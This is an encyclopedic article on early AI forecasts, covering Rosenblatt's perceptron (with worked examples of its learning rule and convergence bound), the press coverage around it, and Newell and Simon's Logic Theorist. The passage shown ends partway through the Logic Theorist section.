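# Predictions of human-level machine intelligence in the 1950s and 1960s: perceptrons, symbolic programs and fuzzy logic

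## The machines, the words and the dates

Between the mid-1950s and about 1970, some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), some of their sponsors and some journalists predicted that machines would soon do every kind of intellectual work that people do. Such a machine is now called human-level machine intelligence. Early writers had no fixed term for it and wrote of machines that think, or of an artificial brain. The machines were not built by the predicted dates, and people still cite the episode as a warning against optimism about AI.

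Researchers of the early 1960s were optimistic about human-level machine intelligence. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many published predictions to their original sources and put the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, though he also found that people commonly exaggerate what the best-known predictions claimed. The perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s to learn to sort patterns, attracted bold claims, but no known claim for it gives a year for human-level intelligence. Most of the forecasts with dates came from people who wrote programs that reason with symbols, or from people close to them. Fuzzy logic came too late to raise such hopes in the early 1960s, although a loose version of the story pairs it with the perceptron. Lotfi Zadeh, the engineer who invented fuzzy sets, dates the idea to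 July 1964.

### A computer of 1958

Rosenblatt first tested the perceptron as a simulation on an IBM 704 belonging to the US Weather Bureau. The 704 was among the most powerful computers a civilian could use. It cost about $2 million, weighed over 30,000 pounds and had 123 customers, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM 704 Electronic Data Processing System*.

The IBM 704 carried out about 40,000 instructions a second on most problems, according to IBM's manual, *704 electronic data-processing machine* (1955). Each instruction was a very small step, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another part of the program. The fast memory consisted of tiny magnetic rings, each holding one binary digit, and customers could have between 4,096 and 32,768 "words" of 36 digits. A word had room for six characters of text, so the largest memory held just under 200,000 characters, roughly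 a short novel, including the program itself. Anything bigger went onto magnetic drums or tape. A reel of tape could store up to 900,000 words but delivered only 2,500 a second, so reading a full reel took six minutes. Programmers usually punched their instructions onto cards, and an operator loaded the cards and pressed a key.

IBM sold the machine for engineering, production scheduling, logistics and similar work, at which it excelled. Its limits came from the way people programmed it. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, had described programming as asking a human calculator how he does a job and then translating his answer into a table of instructions. This method works for a payroll but fails for tasks that people cannot explain how they do. Nobody can write out the rules by which he tells a handwritten O from a handwritten D, and a chess player who knows every rule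 of the game still has to work out which move to make.

This is why learning, pattern recognition and problem solving, which people could do and the 704 could not, looked like the components of intelligence. If a machine could learn from examples, nobody would have to write the missing rules for telling O from D. If it could search for a proof or a checkmate, the programmer would not have to know the route in advance. Nobody had shown that these abilities together would produce a mind, but it was natural to suppose that they would produce one, or most of one.

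Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recalled that the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that finding the essence of great chess playing would reveal the core of human thought. Feigenbaum and McCorduck objected that plenty of brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional. In a 1994 history that Muehlhauser also cites, Harvey Newquist wrote that most researchers at first saw how humans think as a minor problem that would be solved in a few years. Both books were written long after these hopes had faded, and hindsight may have made the researchers seem more naive than they were. Still, the books help explain the early confidence, because anyone who believed chess was the core of intelligence would see progress at chess as progress towards a mind.

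### What the early researchers had to build on

The idea that a brain might be a kind of computing machine was older than the 704. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) treated a nerve cell as a switch that either fires or does not. In their model, a cell fires when enough of its excitatory inputs are active at nearly the same moment and no inhibitory input is active. A cell with two excitatory inputs computes "and" if it needs both to fire, and "or" if one is enough. They proved that for a wide class of logical expressions, one can build a net of such cells that behaves as the expression describes.

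They assumed that a net's structure stays fixed, so their nets did not learn. They knew that real nervous systems change with experience, and showed that one can always replace a changing net with an equivalent one whose connections are fixed, but they added that this was a formal device and did not explain learning. In 1949 the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a mechanism for learning. He suggested that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes the first more effective at firing the second. On this view, a network stores what it has learned in the strength of its connections, which an engineer can try to imitate with adjustable weights.

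Turing started instead with what a thinking machine would have to do. He thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to be worth discussing and replaced it with a game in which a questioner, exchanging written messages, tries to tell a machine from a person. He asked whether any imaginable computer would do well at the game, rather than whether the computers of 1950 would. He assumed a storage capacity of about a billion bits, some 850 times what the 704's largest fast memory could hold.

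Five years later, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name. It proposed a two-month study by ten men in the summer of 1956, based on the conjecture that one can, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. McCarthy and his colleagues conceded that existing computers might be too slow and too small for many of the brain's higher functions, but thought the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". That obstacle makes success hard to date, because one can extrapolate the growth of computer memory but not the arrival of ideas about how to write the programs.

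McCarthy and colleagues also hoped for "a significant advance" on one or more of their problems within the summer. This was optimistic, but they set no date for a machine with a human mind.

### Three research programmes

The Dartmouth proposal included both of the approaches that later competed. McCarthy and colleagues asked how to arrange artificial neurons so that they form concepts, and under a separate heading they speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. Marvin Minsky, later known as a critic of perceptrons, had already built a machine to simulate learning in nerve nets and written his doctoral thesis on the subject.

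Researchers who build learning networks show the network examples and let a procedure adjust the strength of its connections until its answers are correct, instead of writing down the rule for a task. The best-known example is the perceptron, which classifies a pattern by comparing a weighted sum of signals with a threshold, and adjusts the weights through experience.

A symbolic program transforms explicit symbols, such as the formulas of a proof or the pieces on a chessboard, according to rules that a programmer has written. The standard early example is the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Its makers could follow its steps like an argument on paper, which nobody can do with a table of connection weights.

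Fuzzy sets are a mathematical concept, not a design for a machine. An object either belongs to an ordinary set or does not, but it can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree from 0 to 1. A man of middling height, for example, might belong to the set of tall men to degree 0.4. Fuzzy logic, which grew out of fuzzy sets after 1965, is reasoning with statements that can be true to a degree. Zadeh had pattern classification in mind when he worked out the theory of fuzzy sets, which connects it to the perceptron and may be one reason people later lumped the two together.

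In 1955, four people included both networks and symbolic programs in one request for funds. *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a popular history published in IEEE Spectrum in 2021, describes the builders of networks and the writers of symbolic programs as rivals for the same money, each group convinced that it was on the way to general intelligence. That is a fair description of their later quarrel, but it fits 1955 less well.

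### Four kinds of statement

People made four different kinds of statement about thinking machines in the 1950s and 1960s, and later writers often quote them as though they were all predictions.

An *in-principle claim* is a claim only that such a machine is possible. The Dartmouth conjecture is one, and so is the idea behind Turing's question about imaginable computers. Such claims have no timetable, so the disappointments of the 1970s are not evidence against them.

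An *open-ended expectation* goes further, because the speaker thinks the machine will come, but it has no date. Simon told an audience in 1957 that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Muehlhauser finds it unclear what Simon meant by this and notes the lack of an explicit timeline. Without one, it is hard to say when the remark turned out false, though it can fairly be called rash.

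A *dated forecast* names a year or a span of years. Turing made one in the same paper as his in-principle question. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play his game well enough to mislead an average questioner fairly often. One has to check what event each date refers to. In his 1957 talk, Simon also predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. That forecast is easy to test, but it bears on human-level intelligence only if one takes chess to be the core of the mind.

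Some predictions give only a loose time span. Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation". In 1961 he had said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and lived until 2016, so this also implies a span of years, but "may" commits him to little more than a possibility.

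The remaining kind is the *press attribution*, a forecast reported by a journalist. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1970 Brad Darrach, writing in *Life* magazine, quoted Minsky as promising a machine of average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. A reporter may have quoted a researcher correctly, and the researcher may have reasons to disown a remark that proved wrong. Without a text or recording from the researcher, though, a press attribution is better evidence of what the public was reading than of what the researcher believed.

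Readers can easily confuse predictions about perceptrons with those about symbolic programs, even in a careful essay. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) begins its list of overconfident predictions with the *Times* report on the perceptron, which carried a forecast of a walking, talking, conscious machine but gave no date. The next prediction is Simon's, from 1960, that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. Mitchell, a computer scientist, notes the change from perceptrons to symbolic AI, but a hurried reader may still think that the perceptron's inventor promised a human-level machine by 1980.

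### Chronology, 1943 to 1973

The dates below for the forecasts and official reports follow Muehlhauser and Mitchell. Historians disagree about how the period ended. Some say the first "AI winter", a time of reduced funding and interest, began around 1973, while Nils Nilsson, who was also an AI researcher, described the decade from about 1975 as boom times.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1943 | McCulloch and Pitts publish their logical model of the nerve cell |
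| 1949 | Hebb proposes that cells which repeatedly fire together strengthen their connection |
| 1950 | Turing publishes *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* |
| August 1955 | McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon write the Dartmouth proposal |
| Summer 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop meets |
| 1957 | Rosenblatt presents the theory behind the perceptron at a congress in Brussels |
| 1957 | Simon gives a computer ten years to become world chess champion |
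| 1958 | The *New York Times* reports on the Navy's demonstration of the perceptron |
| June 1960 | Rosenblatt's team demonstrates the Mark I perceptron, a purpose-built machine |
| 1960 | Simon forecasts machines capable of any human work within twenty years |
| 1961 | Claude Shannon expects something close to a science-fiction robot in 10 or 15 years |
| 1962 | The mathematician I. J. Good guesses 1978 for an explosive growth of machine intelligence |
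| July 1964 | Zadeh conceives the idea of graded membership |
| 1965 | Zadeh publishes "Fuzzy Sets" |
| 1966 | A US advisory committee sees no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text |
| 1967 | Minsky expects a substantial solution of artificial intelligence within a generation |
| 1969 | Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, on the limits of simple networks |
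| 1970 | *Life* prints the three-to-eight-year forecast that Minsky denies having made |
| 1972 | Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists answer a survey on when machines will reach adult human level |
| 1973 | James Lighthill's critical report on AI appears in Britain |

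## The case for perceptrons

Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron to model how a brain might store what it has learned. He worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, where the US Office of Naval Research began to support his project in July 1957.

In *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton*, an article for his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) explained why recognising shapes is hard. If a square always appeared in the same place, at the same angle and size, a machine could recognise it by comparing it with a library of stored pictures. But real squares vary in all three. An engineer could build a machine that first shifts every image to a standard position and size, but Rosenblatt thought such a machine would be extremely cumbersome. It would also fail on things that have no rigid shape, such as a man or an ocean wave. He wanted a machine that could see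 a limited sample of men and then recognise any man, in any posture or costume.

### From light sensors to an answer

A simple perceptron for images has three layers. The first is a grid of light sensors, each of which is either on or off.

The second layer consists of association units. Each unit receives signals from several sensors, which the builder picks at random. Some connections are excitatory and others are inhibitory. The unit subtracts the inhibitory signals from the excitatory ones and fires if the result reaches a threshold. For example, a unit with three excitatory connections, one inhibitory connection and a threshold of two fires when light falls on two of its excitatory sensors and the inhibitory one stays dark. It also fires when light falls on all three excitatory sensors, whether or not the inhibitory one is lit.

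The third layer, in the simplest machine, is a single response unit. Every association unit has a connection to it, and each connection has its own weight, which can be positive or negative. The response unit adds up the weights of all the association units that are firing. If *a*ᵢ is 1 when unit *i* fires and 0 when it does not, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of its connection, the sum is

*s* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

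The machine answers, for example, "square" if *s* is above zero and "circle" if it is below. Learning changes only these weights, not the random connections between the sensors and the association units.

Random wiring can be useful even though no association unit detects corners or curves. Two squares on roughly the same part of the grid activate many of the same sensors, and therefore many of the same association units. A square and a circle have fewer units in common. If training strengthens the units that fire for one square, it therefore also helps the perceptron recognize the next square.

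Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, a technical paper in the journal *Psychological Review*, stated this idea as a condition. The machine will do better than chance on squares it has not been shown before if the units that fire for one square are more likely than the average unit to fire for another square, and less likely than the average unit to fire for a circle. Rosenblatt argued that for most simple geometric shapes one can choose the thresholds and the numbers of connections so that the condition holds. He also analysed random patterns of dots that an experimenter sorts arbitrarily into two classes. A perceptron could memorise many of these patterns, but it would do no better than chance on new ones, because nothing connects them with the old.

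### The learning rules of 1958 and 1962

The main learning rule in Rosenblatt's 1958 articles differs from the one now called the perceptron rule. The association units form two groups, one favouring the answer 1 and the other the answer 0, and the group with the stronger total signal wins. Any unit that fires gains strength, so its signal counts for more the next time. The winning answer also sends a signal back to its own group, which might double the activity of the units there, so that group gains strength faster than the other.

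To train this machine, the experimenter shows it a square and forces the answer 1, then shows it a circle and forces the answer 0, repeating this with 100 or 200 examples of each. A new square will then set off many units in the first group that earlier squares have strengthened, and fewer units in the second group that circles have strengthened, so the machine should answer 1.

Under this scheme, the machine strengthens its units in the same way whether or not it would have found the right answer unaided. Shapes can therefore gain an advantage just by being larger or more frequent, a bias that Rosenblatt admitted in the technical paper. There he also described a variant with punishment as well as reward, in which the active units can lose strength after a wrong answer. He thought this change would let a perceptron learn by trial and error.

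Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, his long book on the theory, gave a formal definition of an error-correction procedure. The weights stay as they are after a correct answer. After a wrong one, the connections that were active change in the direction that favours the right answer. In the usual modern notation, *x* is the list of signals that reach the response unit, *w* is the list of weights, and *y* is the correct label, +1 or −1. After a mistake,

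new *w* = old *w* + *y* × *x*

The machine adds the input to the weights if it should have answered +1, and subtracts it if it should have answered −1. If a signal is zero, its weight does not change.

In Rosenblatt's machine, *x* is the list of association units, with a 1 for each unit that fires. Hardt and Recht (2021), in their machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, instead describe the perceptron as computing a weighted sum of the pixels. Their account of the learning rule is fair, but it omits the random layer. That layer matters because, as Rosenblatt pointed out, a machine whose sensors connect directly to the response unit cannot learn every way of sorting images into two classes, whatever its weights.

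### Learning logical OR by hand

The logical operation OR is small enough to work through on paper. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the correct answer is −1 if both are 0 and +1 otherwise. The machine also needs a third input that always equals 1, whose weight works as an adjustable threshold. Without it, the sum for two zeros would be zero whatever the weights.

All three weights start at zero. The four cases repeat in the same order: 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, 1 and 1. A sum of exactly zero counts as a mistake, because it corresponds to neither answer.

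In the first case, the signals are (0, 0, 1) and the sum is 0, which is a mistake because the right answer is −1. The machine therefore subtracts the signals from the weights and gets (0, 0, −1). In the second case, (0, 1, 1), the sum is −1 when it should be positive, so the machine adds the signals to the weights and gets (0, 1, 0). Learning takes nine corrections in all.

| Correction | Round | Signals | Right answer | Sum before | Weights after |
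|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0, −1) |
| 2 | 1 | (0, 1, 1) | +1 | −1 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | 1 | (1, 0, 1) | +1 | 0 | (1, 1, 1) |
| 4 | 2 | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | 1 | (1, 1, 0) |
| 5 | 3 | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | 0 | (1, 1, −1) |
| 6 | 3 | (0, 1, 1) | +1 | 0 | (1, 2, 0) |
| 7 | 4 | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | 0 | (1, 2, −1) |
| 8 | 4 | (1, 0, 1) | +1 | 0 | (2, 2, 0) |
| 9 | 5 | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | 0 | (2, 2, −1) |

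With the weights (2, 2, −1), the sums for the four cases are −1, 1, 1 and 3. All have the right sign, so the weights never change again. If the four cases are the corners of a square, these weights describe a straight line that separates the corner (0, 0) from the other three. Two classes of points are linearly separable if a straight line, or a flat surface in more dimensions, can divide them without error.

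### The convergence theorem

The convergence theorem states that if some set of weights solves the problem, and every example keeps coming back, the error-correction procedure will find a solution in a finite time, whatever weights it starts from. The OR machine's success was therefore not luck, even though several corrections undid part of an earlier one. H. D. Block, who worked with Rosenblatt, and the mathematician Albert Novikoff published proofs in 1962. Rosenblatt had his own version, which his former student Nagy (2011) restates in *Frank Rosenblatt, my distinguished advisor*.

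Another form of the theorem limits the number of mistakes. Let *R* be the length of the longest input vector. For any set of weights that separates the classes, let γ (gamma) be the distance from its boundary to the nearest example. A machine that starts with all its weights at zero will then make at most (*R*/γ)² corrections.

The proof compares how far the machine's weight vector extends in the direction of the chosen separator with the vector's total length. Each correction adds at least γ to the first quantity, so after *k* corrections it is at least *k*γ. The machine makes a correction only when its sum is zero or has the wrong sign, so each correction adds at most *R*² to the squared length. After *k* corrections the length is therefore at most *R*√*k*. A vector cannot extend further in any direction than its length, so *k*γ is at most *R*√*k*, and *k* is at most (*R*/γ)².

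For OR, the separator (2, 2, −1) has a length of 3, the square root of 4 + 4 + 1. The smallest of its four sums, ignoring the sign, is 1, so the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, γ, is 1/3. The longest input is (1, 1, 1), so *R*² is 3. The bound is therefore 3 divided by 1/9, or 27 corrections, and the machine above needed nine. When classes nearly touch, γ is small and the bound can be very large.

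This was a strong result for a learning machine because success is certain if a solution exists, even though the experimenter doesn't have to know the solution or choose the examples in a clever order. Hardt and Recht also mention a less familiar early theorem that bounded the perceptron's errors on new examples.

This depends, however, on whether a solution exists. Rosenblatt proved that for any way of sorting black-and-white images into two classes, some perceptron has a solution. His proof gives each possible image its own association unit, so a grid of 400 sensors would need 2⁴⁰⁰ units, a number with 121 digits. He conceded that such a machine was uneconomical and of little practical interest. The proof does not show whether a perceptron with a few hundred random units can solve a particular task. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert later emphasized this problem with tasks such as exclusive-or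 and parity.

### Demonstrations and simulations, 1958 to 1960

The proofs were published four years after the publicity. In July 1958 Rosenblatt had a theory of the older learning scheme and a program that simulated it. At the Navy's press demonstration, the program ran on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704. The operators fed in two cards, one with squares marked on the left and one with squares marked on the right. After about fifty trials, the computer began to print a different letter for each card.

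Telling squares on the left of a card from squares on the right was an easy task. The two groups can activate entirely separate sensors, which makes them hard to confuse. A programmer could also have written a rule for the task in a few instructions. The demonstration was interesting only because the perceptron learned to do it without being given such a rule. Readers who concluded that it was an electronic brain were inferring more than the demonstration had shown.

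Squares and circles that can appear anywhere on the grid are a better test. In the magazine article, Rosenblatt considered a perceptron with two groups of 100 association units each, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles. He calculated that its probability of answering correctly would be 0.92 for a shape it had been trained on and 0.85 for a new one. With endless training, both probabilities would settle at 0.887. The probability for familiar shapes falls because the traces of individual squares interfere with one another as they accumulate. More association units would bring the probabilities closer to 1. Rosenblatt called the derivation a proof that the machine could generalise.

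These numbers are predictions from equations, not test scores. Rosenblatt wrote that simulations on the 704 had confirmed all the main predictions, and promised to publish the results separately.

The results appeared in a journal article in March 1960. A simulated perceptron with 500 association units classified 99.8% of test squares and circles correctly after 10,000 training examples. The figures had perfect outlines and a fixed size, and varied only in position and angle. A perceptron with 1,000 units learned to tell the letter X from the letter E without error after 20 examples, although the letters were in different places and tilted by up to 30 degrees. When the letters could be at any angle, accuracy fell to 90% after 60 examples. For upright E and F, which differ by one stroke, accuracy was a little over 80% after 60 examples.

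By 1960 there was good evidence that a perceptron could learn simple shapes from examples, and learn some of them quickly. The scores dropped when the shapes became more alike or more variable, as expected of a method that relies on overlap, but they were still far above the 50% that guessing would give.

Rosenblatt's team demonstrated the purpose-built machine, the Mark I, on 23 June 1960. It had a 20-by-20 grid of 400 photocells, 512 association units and 8 response units. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* dates the Mark I to 1958, a common mistake. In July 1958 reporters saw only the simulation on the 704.

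Smithsonian magazine also describes a film from the mid-1960s that shows how the training worked. A researcher projects slides of faces and has two switches in front of him, labeled "man / woman" and "wrong / right". The machine classifies the long-haired Beatle George Harrison as a woman, and the researcher tells it that it is wrong. He is supplying the labels for the error-correction rule.

Nagy thinks the Mark I was important because it learned to recognise letters through correction. Recognising letters was not new, since companies had been selling letter-reading machines for several years. He adds that most of the Navy's money went into building machines, while most of the significant results came from simulations on general-purpose computers. Those simulations were therefore better evidence for the theory than the Mark I was.

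### Why Rosenblatt thought it resembled a brain

Sorting squares from circles is far simpler than human thought, but Rosenblatt had other reasons to think his approach was right. He objected to most earlier models of the brain because they were logical designs that needed every connection in its proper place to carry out a particular procedure. Nobody knew the brain's wiring diagram, and he suspected that nobody ever would. He also assumed that the connections that matter for learning differ from one animal to another and are largely random at birth, in which case a theory that required exact wiring could not be true of the brain.

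In the technical paper, Rosenblatt claimed that he could predict how a perceptron would learn using only statistics, from six measurable quantities: the numbers of excitatory and inhibitory connections to each association unit, the threshold, the share of responses to which a unit connects, and the numbers of association units and response units. He complained that psychologists at the time fitted curves to the behaviour of rats and adjusted the constants when the curves failed. Experimenters could prove his own theory wrong, because they could measure its quantities independently of the behaviour it predicted. This was a serious scientific argument, and it did not depend on building a thinking machine soon.

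The same design makes perceptrons tolerant of faults. In a logical circuit, one broken part may stop the whole machine. A perceptron spreads each thing it has learned across a large share of its units, so if some of them fail, it becomes slightly worse at everything rather than losing any single memory. The psychologist Karl Lashley and others had found signs of this kind of memory in living brains, and Rosenblatt later wrote that he first proposed the perceptron to explain it.

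Rosenblatt claimed in the magazine article that the perceptron contradicted nothing known about the nervous system, but he admitted that no physiologist had found anything in a nerve cell that corresponded to the changing strength of an association unit. He answered that the change would be very hard to detect, and that every theory of learning in the nervous system had to assume something similar. Both replies are reasonable, but the perceptron's resemblance to the brain was weakest in its most important part, because all of its learning depended on this one assumption.

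He also stressed the perceptron's economy. Earlier models that could do anything comparable were, he wrote, of a completely prohibitive size and cost, whereas a perceptron could learn a non-trivial task with a few hundred units. He contrasted this with the ten billion nerve cells of the human brain. A reader could infer that if a few hundred units can learn to tell squares from circles, a machine with billions of them might learn almost anything. In 1958 nobody had shown whether ability grows with size in this way.

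### The machine that forms its own concepts

Rosenblatt's boldest scientific claim was about learning without a teacher. He had noticed that the basic perceptron of 1958, when left alone by the experimenter, eventually gives the same answer to every input.

Rosenblatt announced that he had found a proof that a small change fixes this. If the strength of each association unit decays at a rate proportional to its size, he wrote, the machine "will form its own concepts". It would sort the stimuli of "any arbitrary environment" into classes by similarity, with no human training, and he called it the first non-biological system known to do so. This was the closest his 1958 writing came to giving a reason to expect an artificial mind, because a machine that could really do this in any environment would have needed no programmer or teacher.

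The article simplifies the theorem, omits the proof, and claims only that the concepts "tend to be meaningful". The technical paper makes a much narrower claim. In it, Rosenblatt imagines showing the machine a random series of stimuli from two dissimilar classes, until it consistently answers 1 to members of one class and 0 to members of the other. He reported that simulations on the 704 had produced this result. This was remarkable for a machine in 1958, but it involved only two clearly different kinds of stimulus, not an arbitrary environment.

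In his 1962 book, Rosenblatt was also more exact about generalisation. He reserved the term "pure generalization" for the case where a machine learns a square on the left side of the grid and then has to recognise one on the right, where no earlier square has touched the same sensors. He wrote that simple perceptrons cannot do this and only appear to generalise when a new figure shares many sensors with old ones. The 1958 score of 0.85 was thus for squares in areas that other squares had already covered. He named the inability to generalise to new situations as one of the main deficiencies of three-layer perceptrons, and devoted later chapters to designs with more layers and more kinds of connection.

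Rosenblatt had already described another limit in his 1958 technical paper. A perceptron can learn to name the colour of an object on the left and the shape of an object on the right, but the command "Name the object left of the square" is generally too difficult, because the answer depends on a relation between two things. He compared the machine to patients with brain damage, and wrote that abstract thought of this kind seemed to require some system "more advanced in principle than the perceptron". In 1962 he wrote that creative imagery and a concept of self were so far beyond existing perceptrons that he saw no need to discuss them further.

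### What the Navy expected and what Rosenblatt said

Few newspaper readers in 1958 could have known about these limits. On 8 July the *New York Times* printed a report from the news agency United Press International (UPI) on the demonstration with the 704. According to its opening sentence, which Hardt and Recht reprint, the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

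Further down, the report attributes a more careful remark to Rosenblatt, that it would be possible in principle to build brains that could reproduce themselves and would be conscious of their existence. The sentence about the Navy also mentions reproduction and consciousness, but as things the Navy expected. Perhaps the reporter, or someone at the Navy, turned what Rosenblatt thought possible into an expectation. Without the Navy's own statement, we can't tell whether this happened or who did it.

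The talk of reproduction was less strange than it looks now, because self-copying machines were a respectable subject for mathematicians. In the same month, Naval Research Reviews (1958), a Navy magazine, described a University of Michigan group that was studying what machines can and cannot do in theory, including whether they can reproduce. The Navy office that paid for the perceptron also partly funded this group. But the group's theoretical work was no reason to think that the perceptron would reproduce.

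On 13 July the *Times* followed with the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Smithsonian magazine quotes the Cornell computer scientist Kilian Weinberger as saying that the public concluded from such stories that one could build a brain that could do everything people do.

Some of these claims came from Rosenblatt himself. He had written in a report of January 1957 that machines of this sort should ultimately be able to translate languages and solve problems by inductive logic. His magazine article begins by comparing the perceptron with the human-like machines of science fiction, then says that "we are now about to witness the birth of such a machine". A line under the title describes a machine that responds "like the human mind". Open Book Collective's *Perceptron*, a notice for a recent book on the machine, blames its financial supporters, the press and its inventor alike, and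 the opening of the article supports that judgment.

The end of the same article is much more sober. Rosenblatt thought that a perceptron could in principle read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. He placed an automatic translator one stage beyond that, and thought it might need an ordinary computer to help with grammar. In the more distant future he imagined automatic pilots, and a robot passenger on a spacecraft that could describe what it found. He wrote that such speculation "cannot really be evaluated at this time". The theory was still new, and the cost of an association unit had to fall to a few hundredths of what it was. He told readers not to expect practical applications in the immediate future.

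Rosenblatt wrote that a new field of research had come of age, whether the next stage took "two years or ten years". That stage involved extending the theory, making the parts cheaper, building better sensors, and testing machines on problems as hard as speech and human faces. Read with the paragraph before it, the sentence does not forecast a date for human-level intelligence. The only firm date in the article is for a working model, which he expected within a year. The public demonstration of the Mark I came about two years later.

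In his March 1961 preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt complained about the coverage. He wrote that the popular press had taken up the first announcement with the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He quoted a headline from an Oklahoma newspaper, "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks", and said it was hardly likely to inspire scientific confidence.

Rosenblatt gave two other reasons why many scientists had reacted badly to the perceptron. One was that his own side's early reports had lacked mathematical rigour. The other, which he thought perhaps the most important, was that critics had misunderstood his purpose. They judged the perceptron as an invention for recognising patterns or as a step towards artificial intelligence, but he insisted that it was "first and foremost a brain model". His technical paper of 1958 supports him, because it is about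 psychology throughout. But he had called his other article of that year "The Design of an Intelligent Automaton", so it is hard to blame the critics for thinking he was aiming at artificial intelligence.

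## The case for symbolic programs

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy set out to build intelligent machines, and they thought the computer was already the right kind of machine. Its buyers used it mostly for calculation, but the codes in its memory can just as well stand for words, chess pieces or logical formulas. A person working on a proof starts with some expressions and changes them into others according to rules. If thinking consists of this, a computer can think without artificial nerve cells once somebody finds the right programs.

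In 1957 Newell and Shaw wrote that the Logic Theorist, which they had built with Simon, finds proofs "in much the same way as a human does". They said it manipulates symbols, tries different methods and changes some of its processes in the light of experience. *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, credits Simon and Newell with making the idea that brains and computers are both symbol processors central to the field.

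Minsky came to a similar view by asking what the word "intelligence" means. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey he finished in October 1960, he wrote that it denotes little more than the performances "which we happen to respect, but do not understand". Anyone who takes a program apart finds high-level routines that only hand control to other routines, and low-level ones that carry out trivial operations, but no part that is itself intelligent. Minsky thought the same might be true of people, in which case the lack of such a part is no evidence that computers cannot think. According to Time's *Machines with Experience*, he told a conference that an irrational reverence for human intelligence was making the question needlessly hard.

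The four men differed on some points. Newell and Simon wanted programs that solve problems as people do, whereas Minsky expected some of the best methods to be ones that no human uses. McCarthy, who introduced the programming language LISP in 1958, proposed machines that store knowledge explicitly and reason from it (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022, *A Brief History of AI*).

### How the Logic Theorist searched for a proof

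Newell, Shaw and Simon tested the Logic Theorist on the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derive theorems of elementary logic from five axioms. The theorems are about statements built with words such as "not", "or" and "implies". In this system, "p implies q" is short for "not-p or q".

In *The Logic Theory Machine*, Newell and Simon (1956) described a program that looked for proofs using heuristics, rules of thumb like those they had seen people use. Searching through possible steps towards a goal in this way is called heuristic search. Heuristics reduce the number of steps to try, at the risk of missing a solution. Newell and Simon contrasted their program with systematic procedures, such as applying every rule to every axiom, then every rule to all the results, and so on. Such a procedure would find a proof eventually, but usually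 far too late.

The most important heuristic was to work backwards. The program starts from the theorem it has to prove and looks for an axiom or earlier theorem from which it would follow in one step. Often that step also requires a statement that is still unproved, and proving it becomes a new problem. The program makes a quick attempt at the new problem and, if that fails, puts it at the end of a list to return to later.

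A small example needs only two of its methods. In *detachment*, the program looks for a known statement "a implies b", where b is the target, and a becomes the new problem. In *chaining*, the target has the form "a implies c". The program looks for a known statement "a implies b", which leaves "b implies c" to prove. Its quick attempt is *substitution*, which checks whether a problem is a known statement with other expressions in place of the letters.

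Suppose the target is "p implies p", and the program knows two axioms and one earlier theorem:

- A: (x or x) implies x
- B: (x or y) implies (y or x)
- C: x implies (x or x)

The search then goes as follows.

| Step | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Substitution on the target | No known statement fits |
| 2 | Detachment with A | New problem: "(p implies p) or (p implies p)". Substitution fails, so it goes on the list |
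| 3 | Detachment with B, reading the target as "not-p or p" | New problem: "p or not-p". Substitution fails, so it goes on the list |
| 4 | Detachment with C | No fit |
| 5 | Chaining with A, then with B | No fit, because neither begins with a single letter |
| 6 | Chaining with C, as "p implies (p or p)" | New problem: "(p or p) implies p" |
| 7 | Substitution on the new problem | It is A with p in place of x, so the proof is complete |

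The finished proof has two lines: p implies (p or p), and (p or p) implies p. Steps 2 and 3 added nothing to it. A longer list of known theorems leads to many more such unnecessary steps, and most of the work of designing the program went into limiting them.

### Thirty-eight theorems and an objection

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter. *The Logic Theorist and its children* adds that one of its proofs was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's own, and that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* was unwilling to publish a short article with the program as co-author.

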